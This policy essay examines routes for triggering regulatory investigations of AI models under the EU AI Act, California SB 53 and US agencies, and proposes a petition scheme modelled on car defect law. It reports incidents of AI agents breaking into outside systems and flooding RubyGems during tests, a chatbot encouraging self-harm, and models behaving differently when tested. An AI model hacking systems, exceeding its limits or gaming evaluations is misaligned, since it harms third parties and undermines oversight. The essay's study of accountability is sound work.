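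European data protection law gives complainants stronger rights. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, when someone complains to a data protection authority about the use of their personal data, the authority must tell them about the progress or outcome within three months. If it doesn't, they can go to court. Authorities across the EU already operate this system. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed such a complaint for a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children. But the right only covers problems involving the filer's own data, so it wouldn't help someone who found that a model gives dangerous medical advice to strangers.

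### People on the inside

The AI Office's whistleblower tool, which opened at the end of November 2025, accepts reports about the developers of general-purpose models and is the only one of the three forms that people can use anonymously. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and managers among those who can use it. They report through a secure inbox, where they can follow their report's progress and answer questions without giving their names.

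An insider can know things that no user could, such as whether a developer saw a fault in testing and released the model anyway. The whistleblower tool might have helped in a case like the General Motors ignition switch. But the Commission doesn't promise whistleblowers a decision by a set date, and most people who come across harmful behaviour have no professional connection to the developer.

### Writing to an American agency

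California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. A report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Under the Act, the office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

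Reports from the public also have to meet the same threshold as reports from developers, which rules out the case of the self-harm chatbot. Even Hugging Face would have had trouble reporting the break-in to its own systems, because the office decided that the break-in fell below the threshold. And ordinary people rarely know whether an event involved a developer's internal use of a model.

SB 53 does more for insiders. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report certain dangers or violations to the attorney general. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and to give employees who report through it monthly updates on the investigation, which the developer's own staff conduct.

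Watchdog groups can accuse a developer of breaking the law, but they have no special standing. In February 2026 Fortune reported that one of them, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. The group alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework. SB 53 does not require the attorney general to tell the group whether the accusation led to any action.

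State attorneys general can also investigate under general consumer protection laws. Anyone can send them a complaint, but they act for the state, not for the person who complained. The California lawsuit against OpenAI in November shows how much an attorney general can do without an AI-specific duty to investigate, but it doesn't help someone whose complaint the same office sets aside.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, has similar discretion. Its rules let members of the public request an investigation but don't make them a party to it. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI over GPT-4. That July, The Washington Post reported that the agency had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records. The complaint may have helped prompt the demand, but ChatGPT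 was so widely discussed at the time that the FTC would probably have noticed it anyway.

The FTC can also study an industry without accusing anyone. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to provide information about how their companion chatbots affect children. The agency chose the companies and the questions itself. The subject is close to that of the hypothetical self-harm complaint, and the orders show that the FTC can get the records an investigator would need.

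California may soon do more, though its proposals have not become law. On 18 November 2026 the governor published recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing during training and after release, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown. They would also let the state limit the use of AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

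Nothing in the announcement would let a member of the public demand an investigation. Wider incident reporting could still help the public a little, because SB 53 uses the same definition of a critical safety incident for companies and the public. If the state broadens that definition, people outside the companies will also be able to report more. The emergency office could still ignore their reports unless the legislature also required it to review them.

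### The routes compared

The last row gives the car petition for comparison.

| Route | Who can use it | What they must show | Deadline for the agency | What the filer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office's own initiative | The AI Office | A possible breach of the rules on models | None | There is no filer |
| Qualified alert | A majority of the scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk | Two weeks from a complete alert | A decision, with no duty to give reasons |
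| Downstream complaint | Companies that build on the model | A reasoned case that the developer broke Articles 53 to 55 | None stated | A reference number, and notice if ineligible |
| AI Office's general complaints tool | Anyone who gives their name | A breach by an AI system that the AI Office supervises, but not of Articles 53 to 55 | None stated | A reference number, and notice if outside the remit |
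| Complaint to a national authority | Anyone | Grounds to think someone broke the AI Act | Depends on national procedures | Depends on national procedures |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the developer | A suspected breach, including of the rules on models | None stated | Contact through a secure inbox |
| Public report under SB 53 | Anyone | A critical safety incident | None | No right to a reply |
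| State attorney general or FTC | Anyone | A suspected breach of the laws they enforce | None | No right to a decision |
| Defect petition for a car | Any interested person | Facts that the filer claims make a defect order necessary | 120 days | A grant, or a denial with published reasons |

Nearly all the AI routes depend on whether someone broke a rule. A car owner can report that the steering fails without knowing the rules. The qualified alert is the only European route that works similarly, and it is open to 60 people, who must act together.

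### The first European test

The AI Office's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what starts one in practice. Models from both companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests in summer 2026. On 31 July, a Commission official told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before the news became public, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

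News reports differ on when the formal follow-up came. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, so the date is likely reliable. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* on 26 August. Virkkunen wouldn't name the developers. The Commission asked how developers prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also questioned more than 30 AI companies about copyright.

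The names became public in October, when dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on the 9th that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), Virkkunen had named both companies in an interview and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests.

Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, dates the requests to the two companies to October. But the topics Virkkunen listed in speeches that month (security, external evaluation and monitoring) match those from August. So the two companies were almost certainly among the August recipients, and the public found out in October.

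The Commission also seems to have sent a second round of requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that it asked both companies for additional information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg says the October requests concerned the breaches and any European victims, which sounds more like this second round than the first. If so, both dates are right but refer to different letters.

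### Did anyone outside set it off?

The companies' own disclosures explain the inquiry much better than an outside filing does. No public account mentions a complaint, a qualified alert or any other outside filing as the cause. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office sent its formal requests because it found those documents insufficient.

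Even the disclosures may not fully explain why the AI Office sent questions in August. It had just gained its powers, and it also wrote to companies with no known part in the summer's incidents, so it would probably have sent some questions anyway.

Outsiders did contribute information in September, when independent security researchers, not OpenAI, revealed what OpenAI's agents had done to RubyGems in May, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. This was too late to have prompted the August requests, but it could easily have influenced the second round, since a regulator that learns of an incident from outsiders will naturally ask how many more there are.

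The researchers published their findings online, which was sensible given the alternatives. The general complaints tool does not cover the duty to report serious incidents, because that duty is in Article 55. The other two forms were closed to the researchers unless they built a product on OpenAI's models or had a professional connection to the company. The people who run RubyGems were in the same position, even though agents had flooded their registry.

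Publicity worked because rogue AI agents were already front-page news. Someone with 50 transcripts of a chatbot encouraging self-harm might also find a journalist, but someone who noticed that a model consistently misreads one kind of prescription probably wouldn't. A formal route matters most for dangerous faults like that, which are unlikely to make the news.

In an open letter described by Uuk, three advocacy groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check developers' claims for itself. Several researchers and two members of the European Parliament joined them, but the Commission does not have to follow their advice.

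### Does the Act apply to a model in testing?

Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think this puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

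The wording of Article 55 gives the Commission a reasonable argument that work before release is not entirely exempt. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use, and the word "development" would add very little if it excluded everything before release. Developers can answer that Article 55 applies only to models the Act already covers, so "development" must mean further work on a model already on the market.

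The exemption doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape from a laboratory fits that definition poorly, even when the system breaks into a real company's servers.

The Commission's position is strongest for models that were already on sale and weakest for the unreleased model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale from 9 July, so OpenAI can't easily describe everything it did after that date as testing before release. The Commission could compromise by treating the escape as evidence about the developer's security and risk management for its released models, without claiming to regulate the test itself.

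The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" when it responded to Bloomberg's report of 4 December that formal proceedings were in preparation. Several outlets have nevertheless called these requests an investigation. The equivalent in a car defect case would be a regulator sending the manufacturer a letter without opening a preliminary evaluation.

The answer on testing will affect everyone who might want to start an inquiry, as well as these two companies. If the exemption covers tests that go wrong and harm outsiders, a downstream company or whistleblower who reports such a test will have no breach to cite. Even after a unanimous alert from the scientific panel, the AI Office would be unsure whether it could act until the developer put the model on sale.

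## Who should have a right to an answer about an AI model?

American car law lets anyone petition for a defect investigation. That right would be easy to copy for AI, but AI has far more users than any car has owners, and a chatbot can write a petition in under a minute. Who should have the right depends on what each group can see, why it would file, and how it might misuse an official answer.

### Users and bereaved families

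Users see what the model wrote. Sidhu and colleagues point out that when harm is spread thinly, detecting it can depend entirely on reports from the people affected. But a user usually can't tell whether anyone else got the same reply, or what caused it.

Most users who get a harmful reply will probably close the window without complaining, some because they are ashamed of the conversation and others because they assume nobody would read a complaint. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Since the database's editors began recording formal responses from the companies involved, only 5.8% of new incidents have had one. The paper also found tentative signs that organisations get fuller responses than individual users. The editors may have missed some responses, but most of these incidents had been in the news, and a private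 complaint is unlikely to get a response more often.

A bereaved family may have much more evidence than one bad reply. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after finding months of their 16-year-old son's conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. Other families can't get into the account, or have a lawyer who tells them to say nothing until the case is over. The law should therefore void any settlement term that stops a family from going to the agency, and the agency should keep transcripts confidential.

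The most likely abuse is a cropped screenshot that leaves out the user's long effort to get the model to produce that output. The agency can deal with this by asking for the whole conversation.

### Outside researchers

Researchers can run the same conversation hundreds of times on several companies' models, so their evidence is much easier to check than a user's. But they may not know where to send it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and public databases, and many of the AI researchers consulted didn't know which channels existed. Only three channels accepted anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from seven fields to 53.

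Some flaws affect several developers' models at once, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. They built a form, with six required questions, that can send one report to many recipients. It doesn't yet produce filings for regulators such as the AI Office, but an agency could accept the same format so that researchers wouldn't have to fill out another form.

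Researchers can also lose their accounts for testing a model. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testers. Testers could wait for approval from access programmes that often didn't reply, or break the company's rules and risk suspension. The brief's comparison covered older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so some of these policies have probably changed.

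In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for people who find security flaws, launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith testers and to support them if someone else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Checking whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, for example, isn't security research in the usual sense.

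*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes protecting testers by law from lawsuits and account suspensions, as long as they disclose flaws responsibly and don't misuse the data they find. Any right to petition needs similar protection, because otherwise a developer could stop unwelcome research by closing the tester's account.

Researchers, too, may be tempted to overstate a flaw, because alarming results bring attention. A researcher who petitions should have to state how many attempts they made, since 50 harmful replies in 60 attempts is a far higher failure rate than 50 in 500,000. The agency should also withhold the details of any flaw that others could exploit, because Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

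### Employees and contractors

The best evidence for what insiders can add comes from Kim Gwang-ho, the former Hyundai engineer who received NHTSA's $24.3 million award.

Kim worked on the team that monitored quality and reported an engine fault within the company before going to NHTSA in August 2016. NHTSA opened two investigations the following May. In its *Order Determining Whistleblower Award*, the agency called his documents the "cornerstone" of its case and said it probably wouldn't have learned some of the facts without him. The documents helped the agency disprove Kia's account of why it hadn't recalled cars sooner.

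Kim lost his job. He told Reuters that the award he expected from the United States "outweighed the sacrifice I had to make in South Korea", according to Inquirer's *Hyundai Motor whistleblower receives $24 million, plans to help others speak up* (2021). He had learned about the American law from training that Hyundai provided.

Kim's case alone can't show that awards work in general. Congress created the whistleblower programme in 2015, but NHTSA didn't publish its final rule until December 2024 (Covington, *NHTSA Publishes Whistleblower Program Final Rule*, 2024). In March 2026 NHTSA's *Whistleblower Program* page still listed only Kim's award. The programme doesn't give insiders a right to an answer either, since NHTSA tells them it can't provide updates on matters under consideration.

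An AI version would need bigger fines than California's. NHTSA can pay an award only when penalties exceed $1 million, which is SB 53's maximum for one violation. Even without that threshold, an award of 30% of the maximum would be $300,000, which many AI engineers would consider too little for losing their job and shares. For the earlier example of a developer with $2.6 billion in annual sales, 30% of the maximum EU fine would be about $23 million, close to what Kim received.

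Critics consider SB 53's protection against retaliation narrow. Early drafts would also have covered contractors and board members, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments in September 2025 limited the new protection to employees responsible for dealing with critical safety risks. The Public Press compared the law with federal laws on aviation, cars and railways, which also protect contractors and cover hazards that haven't yet hurt anyone.

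California offers slightly more than the comparison suggests. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee is protected for reporting a violation of the law, including a developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. Protection is narrower for dangers that break no law. It covers only safety staff, and the danger must threaten more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

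The self-harm chatbot would fail the single-incident rule even if the safety team expected it to contribute to 100 suicides, because the deaths would happen in separate conversations over many months. The new provisions would therefore protect an employee who warned the state only if the developer had also broken a law. They would not protect an outside evaluator even then. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee could also sue.

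Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He told the Public Press that if too many people qualified for protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that developers had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. That is a good argument against protecting every leak to a newspaper, but a much weaker one against protecting confidential reports to an agency, which can read a secret document without publishing it. The law should protect both employees and contractors who make such reports about any serious harm.

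### Companies that build on a model

Downstream companies hold the records developers most need. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which model was involved, its version and how the user accessed it. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name, but a downstream company should have all three details in its logs.

Companies that fear their supplier have a strong reason not to use their right, as the AI Office's complaint form for these companies shows. The agency should be able to withhold the company's name from the developer while it decides whether to investigate. If the name comes out, the developer should have to justify any price rise or loss of access the company faces over the following year.

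A downstream company may blame the model for harm that the company's own instructions caused, but investigators can test for this. The company may also be about to launch a rival model, but that shouldn't disqualify it, since a competitor may well be the first to notice a real fault.

### Consumer groups, public authorities and experts

A consumer group with a helpline can link 40 complaints from people who don't know one another. It also continues after any one case ends, as the Center for Auto Safety did during its long dispute over Jeep fires. But campaigning groups need publicity and donors, and the Public Press reports that AI companies fund some AI safety organisations directly. Any group with a special right to file should have to publish its sources of funding.

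Coroners, hospitals and police forces see deaths and injuries that a developer may never hear about. Coroners in England and Wales already have a right to a reply. A coroner who thinks that action could prevent future deaths must write to whoever can take it, and the recipient has 56 days to respond. A foreign government may also have evidence, as Australia did after the breach of its Medicare portal.

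Officials can misuse their position too. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta over a test in which some chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Microsoft received a demand even though its chatbot had declined to rank anyone. Under the definition of a defect proposed earlier, a petition about those rankings would fail at once, because an unflattering opinion isn't serious harm. That definition does more to keep politics out of investigations than a rule about who may file.

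Expert panels are good at recognising dangers that no user has encountered yet, such as a model's ability to help make a weapon, but they are unlikely to notice an everyday fault in a companion chatbot unless someone reports it to them.

### Britain's closed list

Under the UK's Enterprise Act 2002, government-designated consumer bodies can make a "super-complaint" to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that a feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. The CMA must publish within 90 days what it will do, if anything, and why. The designated bodies include the magazine publisher and campaign group Which?, the advice charity Citizens Advice and the Campaign for Real Ale.

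On 28 September 2018 Citizens Advice complained to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that companies in five markets, including broadband and home insurance, overcharged loyal customers by £4.1 billion a year. The CMA replied in 82 days, agreed that there was a problem and recommended action to the regulators concerned. But the financial regulator's ban on charging renewing home and motor insurance customers more than new ones did not take effect until January 2022, more than three years after the complaint.

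The 90-day limit matters. Britain's similar system for complaints about policing has no such limit, and the first complaint took two years to get an answer.

If only organisations on a closed list have a right to an answer, the agency gets a small number of well-prepared complaints from bodies that want to keep their reputation. But everyone else depends on those bodies' priorities, and a family whose case doesn't interest any of them has no right to an answer. The government also chooses who goes on the list. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 reduces that discretion by letting organisations qualify if they meet published criteria.

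### A right to go to court

Section 21 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a 1976 American law, is much more open. Anyone can petition the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate a chemical, and the agency has 90 days to grant or deny the petition. If it denies the petition or does not respond in time, the petitioner can sue. When the petition asks for a new rule, the judge considers the evidence from scratch instead of asking whether the agency's decision was reasonable. The House bill of 1974 would have given car owners a similar right.

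In 2016 a group of non-profits petitioned EPA to ban adding fluoride to drinking water, arguing that it harms children's brains. EPA denied the petition in 2017 and the group sued. Judge Edward Chen held a trial in 2020, waited for a new government study, then held another. In September 2024 he found that fluoridation posed an unreasonable risk and ordered EPA to begin making a rule. It was the first time a court had ordered EPA to start restricting a chemical after the agency denied a petition, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*.

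The Ninth Circuit threw out the order on 21 May 2026. *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) held that Chen had taken over the case by insisting on evidence that both sides had agreed to do without. The judges told him to decide again using only the record of the first trial, and they didn't rule on whether fluoride is harmful. The petitioners then got until 18 October to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to the Court's docket for *Food & Water Watch v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026).

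The right to sue forced EPA to defend its denial in public, but more than nine years after the petition, nobody had a lasting answer. According to Law360's *Food & Water Watch, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the petitioners had asked for $9.5 million in legal fees, and few families or researchers could risk that much. Chen's ruling also had effects before the appeals court overturned it. Beveridge & Diamond link the ruling and the government study to bans on adding fluoride in Utah and Florida in 2025.

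A trial like this would suit AI even less. EPA argued that the judge shouldn't have considered studies that didn't exist when the agency denied the petition. If a court excluded later evidence about an AI model, it would spend years judging a model that nobody used any more. If it allowed later evidence, each new version would bring more and the trial might never end. A researcher with new evidence would do better to file a new petition.

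Court review doesn't have to work this way. In 2009 the CMA's predecessor rejected a super-complaint from the Campaign for Real Ale about contracts that force pubs to buy beer from their landlord. The campaign challenged the decision at a tribunal, and the agency agreed to consult the public and reconsider. It reached the same conclusion in October 2010, about 15 months after the complaint.

### An expert gatekeeper

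The EU's scientific panel is the main example of a gatekeeper for AI. A gatekeeper can filter out weak claims before they reach the agency, and it can safely handle evidence that would be dangerous to publish. The two-week deadline for the panel's alerts is far shorter than the CMA's or EPA's deadlines.

The drawback is that outsiders have to persuade the experts first, and the experts have no duty to answer them. The EU makes this worse by requiring a majority of the panel to agree. Letting any three members send a case forward would keep most of the expertise and remove most of the delay. It still wouldn't help someone who doesn't know any experts, so going through a gatekeeper works better as an extra route than as the only one.

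### Should the right be open to everyone?

Supporters of a closed list can point to ODI, which struggles to answer even the few petitions it receives. That number is also a poor guide to how many petitions an AI agency would receive, because writing a convincing one no longer takes days of work. If the agency has to answer thousands of weak petitions, it will be slower to reach the strong ones.

However, nobody can predict who will notice a defect. A Chevrolet Cobalt owner described the ignition switch fault years before the recall, and independent researchers revealed what OpenAI's agents had done to RubyGems. Neither would have been on a list of designated bodies. Such a list is also most likely to leave out people whose complaints are embarrassing or unfashionable, including many whom a companion chatbot might harm.

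I would give anyone who submits enough evidence a right to an answer, because most of the work comes from answering the same point repeatedly. If an agency receives 10,000 filings and each reasoned decision takes three days of staff time, answering every filing separately would take 30,000 days, or about 127 people working for a year. If those filings concern only 200 suspected faults and the agency publishes one decision for each fault, it would need 600 days, or fewer than three people for a year.

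Evidence is a better filter for petitions than motive, as the Tesla acceleration petition showed. But a short seller may still profit as soon as the agency announces that it has received a petition, even if the agency later denies it. Keeping petitions secret would prevent that, but it would also stop other victims from learning that they should come forward. A better rule would make filers declare any financial interest, publish that declaration with the petition, and punish deliberate lies. The agency should also be able to reject a repeat petition in one paragraph if the petition contains nothing new.

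Judges should have the same small role suggested earlier for car petitions, which is to send back a denial that ignores the petition's main claim. A petitioner should also be able to get a court order requiring an answer if the agency misses its deadline. This gives up the strongest protection in section 21, since an agency that gives a careful but wrong answer would win in court. In return, a petitioner would need only a few pages of argument instead of years of expert witnesses.

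### A graded scheme

The scheme below has four levels. A "file" requires a named official to decide whether to investigate but doesn't commit the agency to doing so.

| Route | Who can use it | What it takes | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | A description of what happened | An acknowledgement within two working days, and later a copy of any decision on that fault |
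| Petition | Anyone who gives the agency their name, which it can keep confidential | Three examples of the same behaviour, a repeatable test, an internal document, or one case of death or serious injury | A reasoned decision within 60 days |
| Industry petition | Organisations that meet published criteria and disclose their funding | Evidence of the same fault in at least two developers' products | A reasoned decision within 90 days |
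| Automatic file | Nobody has to ask | One of the events listed below | A reasoned decision within 14 days |

A user with one transcript can't know whether anyone else has had the same problem, so the agency should search its records and count similar reports towards the three examples required. When it finds enough, everyone who reported the fault and gave their name gains the petitioner's right to an answer. This also lets someone without a lawyer or technical skill get a decision.

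A rejected job applicant would usually get only an acknowledgement, but a civil rights group that had submitted 500 matched pairs of applications would have a repeatable test and could petition on its own.

Employees and downstream companies can petition in confidence and receive the decision through a secure inbox. Neither group needs a faster deadline than a member of the public, but both need the protections against retaliation described above.

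The industry petition draws on super-complaints and is meant for faults that rival models share. The agency may deny a petition about one of those models because that model looks no worse than the others, so a consumer group could ask the agency to look at all of them together. The deadline is longer to allow for the extra testing.

Four events should open a file automatically:

- A developer reports an incident or a near miss.
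- The agency confirms that someone died or suffered a serious injury after a conversation or task in which a model may have played a part.
- Three members of an expert panel ask for a decision.
- The rate of serious complaints about a product at least doubles after an update, and there are at least 20 of them.

The minimum of 20 keeps chance fluctuations from triggering files on small products. If a product normally received ten such complaints a quarter, chance alone would produce 20 or more about once in 300 quarters. A news story could still cause a false alarm, but the official would have two weeks to notice it.

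A 60-day deadline is half the 120 days NHTSA has to answer a car petition, and NHTSA usually misses its deadline. But testing a model is quicker than finding and dismantling a car, and the developer may have replaced the model after 120 days. The agency answering petitions about AI models could take another 30 days if it published a reason.

### The chatbot case, day by day

On Monday 1 March 2027, a user sends the agency a transcript in which the chatbot encourages self-harm after 300 messages. The agency acknowledges it the next day. The agency has no similar reports, so the user has no right to a decision yet.

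On 15 March a researcher who has replayed the end of a long test conversation 3,000 times, and received three harmful replies, files a petition. Because the test is repeatable, the agency must answer by 14 May. Screeners notice that the user's transcript shows the same behaviour and add it to the file.

On 29 March an employee of the developer sends the agency the results of an internal test from the previous autumn, which found the same fault. The results strengthen the case but don't change the deadline. The agency keeps the employee's name from the developer.

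On 8 April a woman reports that her brother has died by suicide, and attaches screenshots from his phone. By 12 April the agency has confirmed the death and the chatbot conversation. It doesn't have to show that the chatbot caused the death. The file becomes automatic, and the deadline moves forward to 26 April. That day the agency decides to investigate and sends the same published decision to the user, the researcher, the employee and the sister.

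Without the death and the internal document, the agency might have denied the petition on 14 May because it had seen nothing wrong in 300 replays. As calculated earlier, that many replays would usually miss a fault that appears once in 1,000. The researcher could then have asked a judge to send the denial back to the agency because its reason didn't address the claim. If the agency had not answered the petition, the researcher could have gone to court on Monday 17 May to demand an answer.

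A consumer group reads the decision of 26 April, tests four rival companion chatbots, and finds that two fail in the same way. The group files an industry petition on 1 June, and the agency has until 30 August to say what it will do about all three products.

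## What should a trigger oblige the agency and the developer to do?

In the chatbot example, the agency decides on 26 April 2027 to investigate. Some of the developer's duties should start before that date, but they should increase only as the evidence of a defect grows. While the agency considers a petition, the developer should mainly have to keep whatever investigators may need later, so a petition that does not lead to an investigation would require little beyond storage. Once an investigation opens, the developer should also have to answer questions and let the agency test the model. If the agency finds a defect, the developer should have to fix it at its own expense.

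### What the agency should publish

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation into Waymo's driverless cars on 17 October 2025, after a news report about one car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. In its opening summary, NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before. Anyone could look up the case number, the behaviour in question and the reason for opening the case.

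An AI agency should publish the case number, the alleged behaviour and its deadline for a decision as soon as it registers a file. Other users may then recognise the behaviour and send in their own transcripts. The entry should also state that the agency hasn't found a defect, because news outlets tend to call any review a probe.

Deadlines also need to apply after an investigation opens, since ODI's preliminary evaluations have run more than a year past their target. An AI agency might have 120 days to publish its findings and get an extension only if it publishes the reason. If it closes the case without finding a defect, it should have to address the filer's main claim, as it would when denying a petition.

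### Keeping the model and the conversations

The developer should have to preserve the version of the chatbot in question within two days of hearing about the file, including the model's weights, hidden instructions, filters and memory system, and the settings that control how much its replies vary. Investigators can buy a ten-year-old car and take it apart, but an old version of a chatbot may exist only on the developer's servers, and the next update can replace it.

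Storing the old version of a model is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which costs about $40 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Running the old version again costs far more because it needs a cluster of specialised chips, so the agency should ask for that only when it is ready to test.

Conversations are harder to preserve because they belong to other people. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had chosen to delete, as possible evidence in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit. OpenAI fought the order on privacy grounds, and its duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

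Investigators can work with much less data. In the chatbot case, the developer could keep conversations of more than 200 messages in which the user mentioned self-harm, plus a random sample of other long conversations for comparison. It would delete both sets when the case closed.

### Questions the developer has to answer

The Safety Act lets NHTSA demand information from manufacturers, and the agency used that power on Waymo in December 2025. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) has 12 requests. The agency asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. For each incident, it wanted the exact software version, video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until 30 seconds after it, and an explanation of the car's decision. It also asked for every relevant test, including unfinished ones, and for any relevant change that Waymo might make in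 the next 120 days.

Waymo had 48 days to reply. If it needed longer, it still had to send whatever it had by the original deadline. A company that doesn't answer fully risks the daily fines described earlier, and NHTSA can ask a court to order it to comply.

Most of this would work for a chatbot with little change. The number of school bus encounters measures exposure, and the equivalent would be the number of long conversations with distressed users. The question about planned changes is especially useful for AI, because investigators would learn of an update before it alters what they are studying.

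Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose, what it wants and the deadline. It may first start a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The power is comparable to NHTSA's, but the AI Office uses it less publicly. NHTSA put its letter to Waymo online, while the Commission at first wouldn't name the developers it had written to. An AI agency should publish its questions when it sends them, and the answers once the confidential parts have been removed.

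### Access for testing

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and require access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The practical rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The draft of those rules also covered access to model weights and infrastructure, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*.

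These powers don't cover older models until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, so a fault in an older model will be harder to investigate for another eight months.

The agency should run the preserved version of the model itself and also test the public product through ordinary paid accounts that the developer can't identify. If the results differ, it should ask why. Access that the developer provides isn't enough by itself, because the developer could send an investigator's conversations to a safer version of the model. Volkswagen did something similar when it sold diesel cars for years with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

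### Warning users and downstream companies

Car owners get letters about a recall, but Waymo didn't have to send any. It owned all the affected cars and had already updated them, so it told NHTSA there was nobody to notify. A developer that runs its model on its own servers could make the same argument.

The argument is weaker for AI, because an update doesn't undo advice that people have already received. Someone who asked a chatbot about a medicine in March may still be taking the wrong dose in May. The developer should have to warn the users it can identify who received a dangerous answer. If the answers were about self-harm, a mass email could itself do harm, so clinicians should help write it and decide who gets it.

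Downstream companies need a more technical warning that covers the affected versions, the circumstances in which the fault appears and what they can do until a fix arrives. They should get it on the same day as the agency. Otherwise a company that runs a companion chatbot might spend weeks adjusting its chatbot's instructions to correct a fault in someone else's model.

The agency should usually require a warning only after it has found a defect. If it has confirmed a death and the warning is simple, it should be able to require one earlier, with a clear statement that the investigation isn't finished.

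### What counts as a fix

A carmaker can repair a defective car, replace it or refund its price. A developer has other options:

| Remedy | What the developer does | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Changes the hidden text that the model reads before a conversation | Takes hours | The effect may fade in long conversations |
| Filter | Adds a program that checks messages or replies | Leaves the model unchanged | Blocks some harmless replies and misses unfamiliar wording |
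| Rollback | Restores an earlier version | Fast, and the earlier behaviour is familiar | Brings back that version's faults |
| Retraining | Changes the model itself | Can deal with the cause | Slow, and may create new faults |
| Withdrawal | Removes the model or one of its features | Stops the behaviour on the developer's own service | Users lose something they may rely on |

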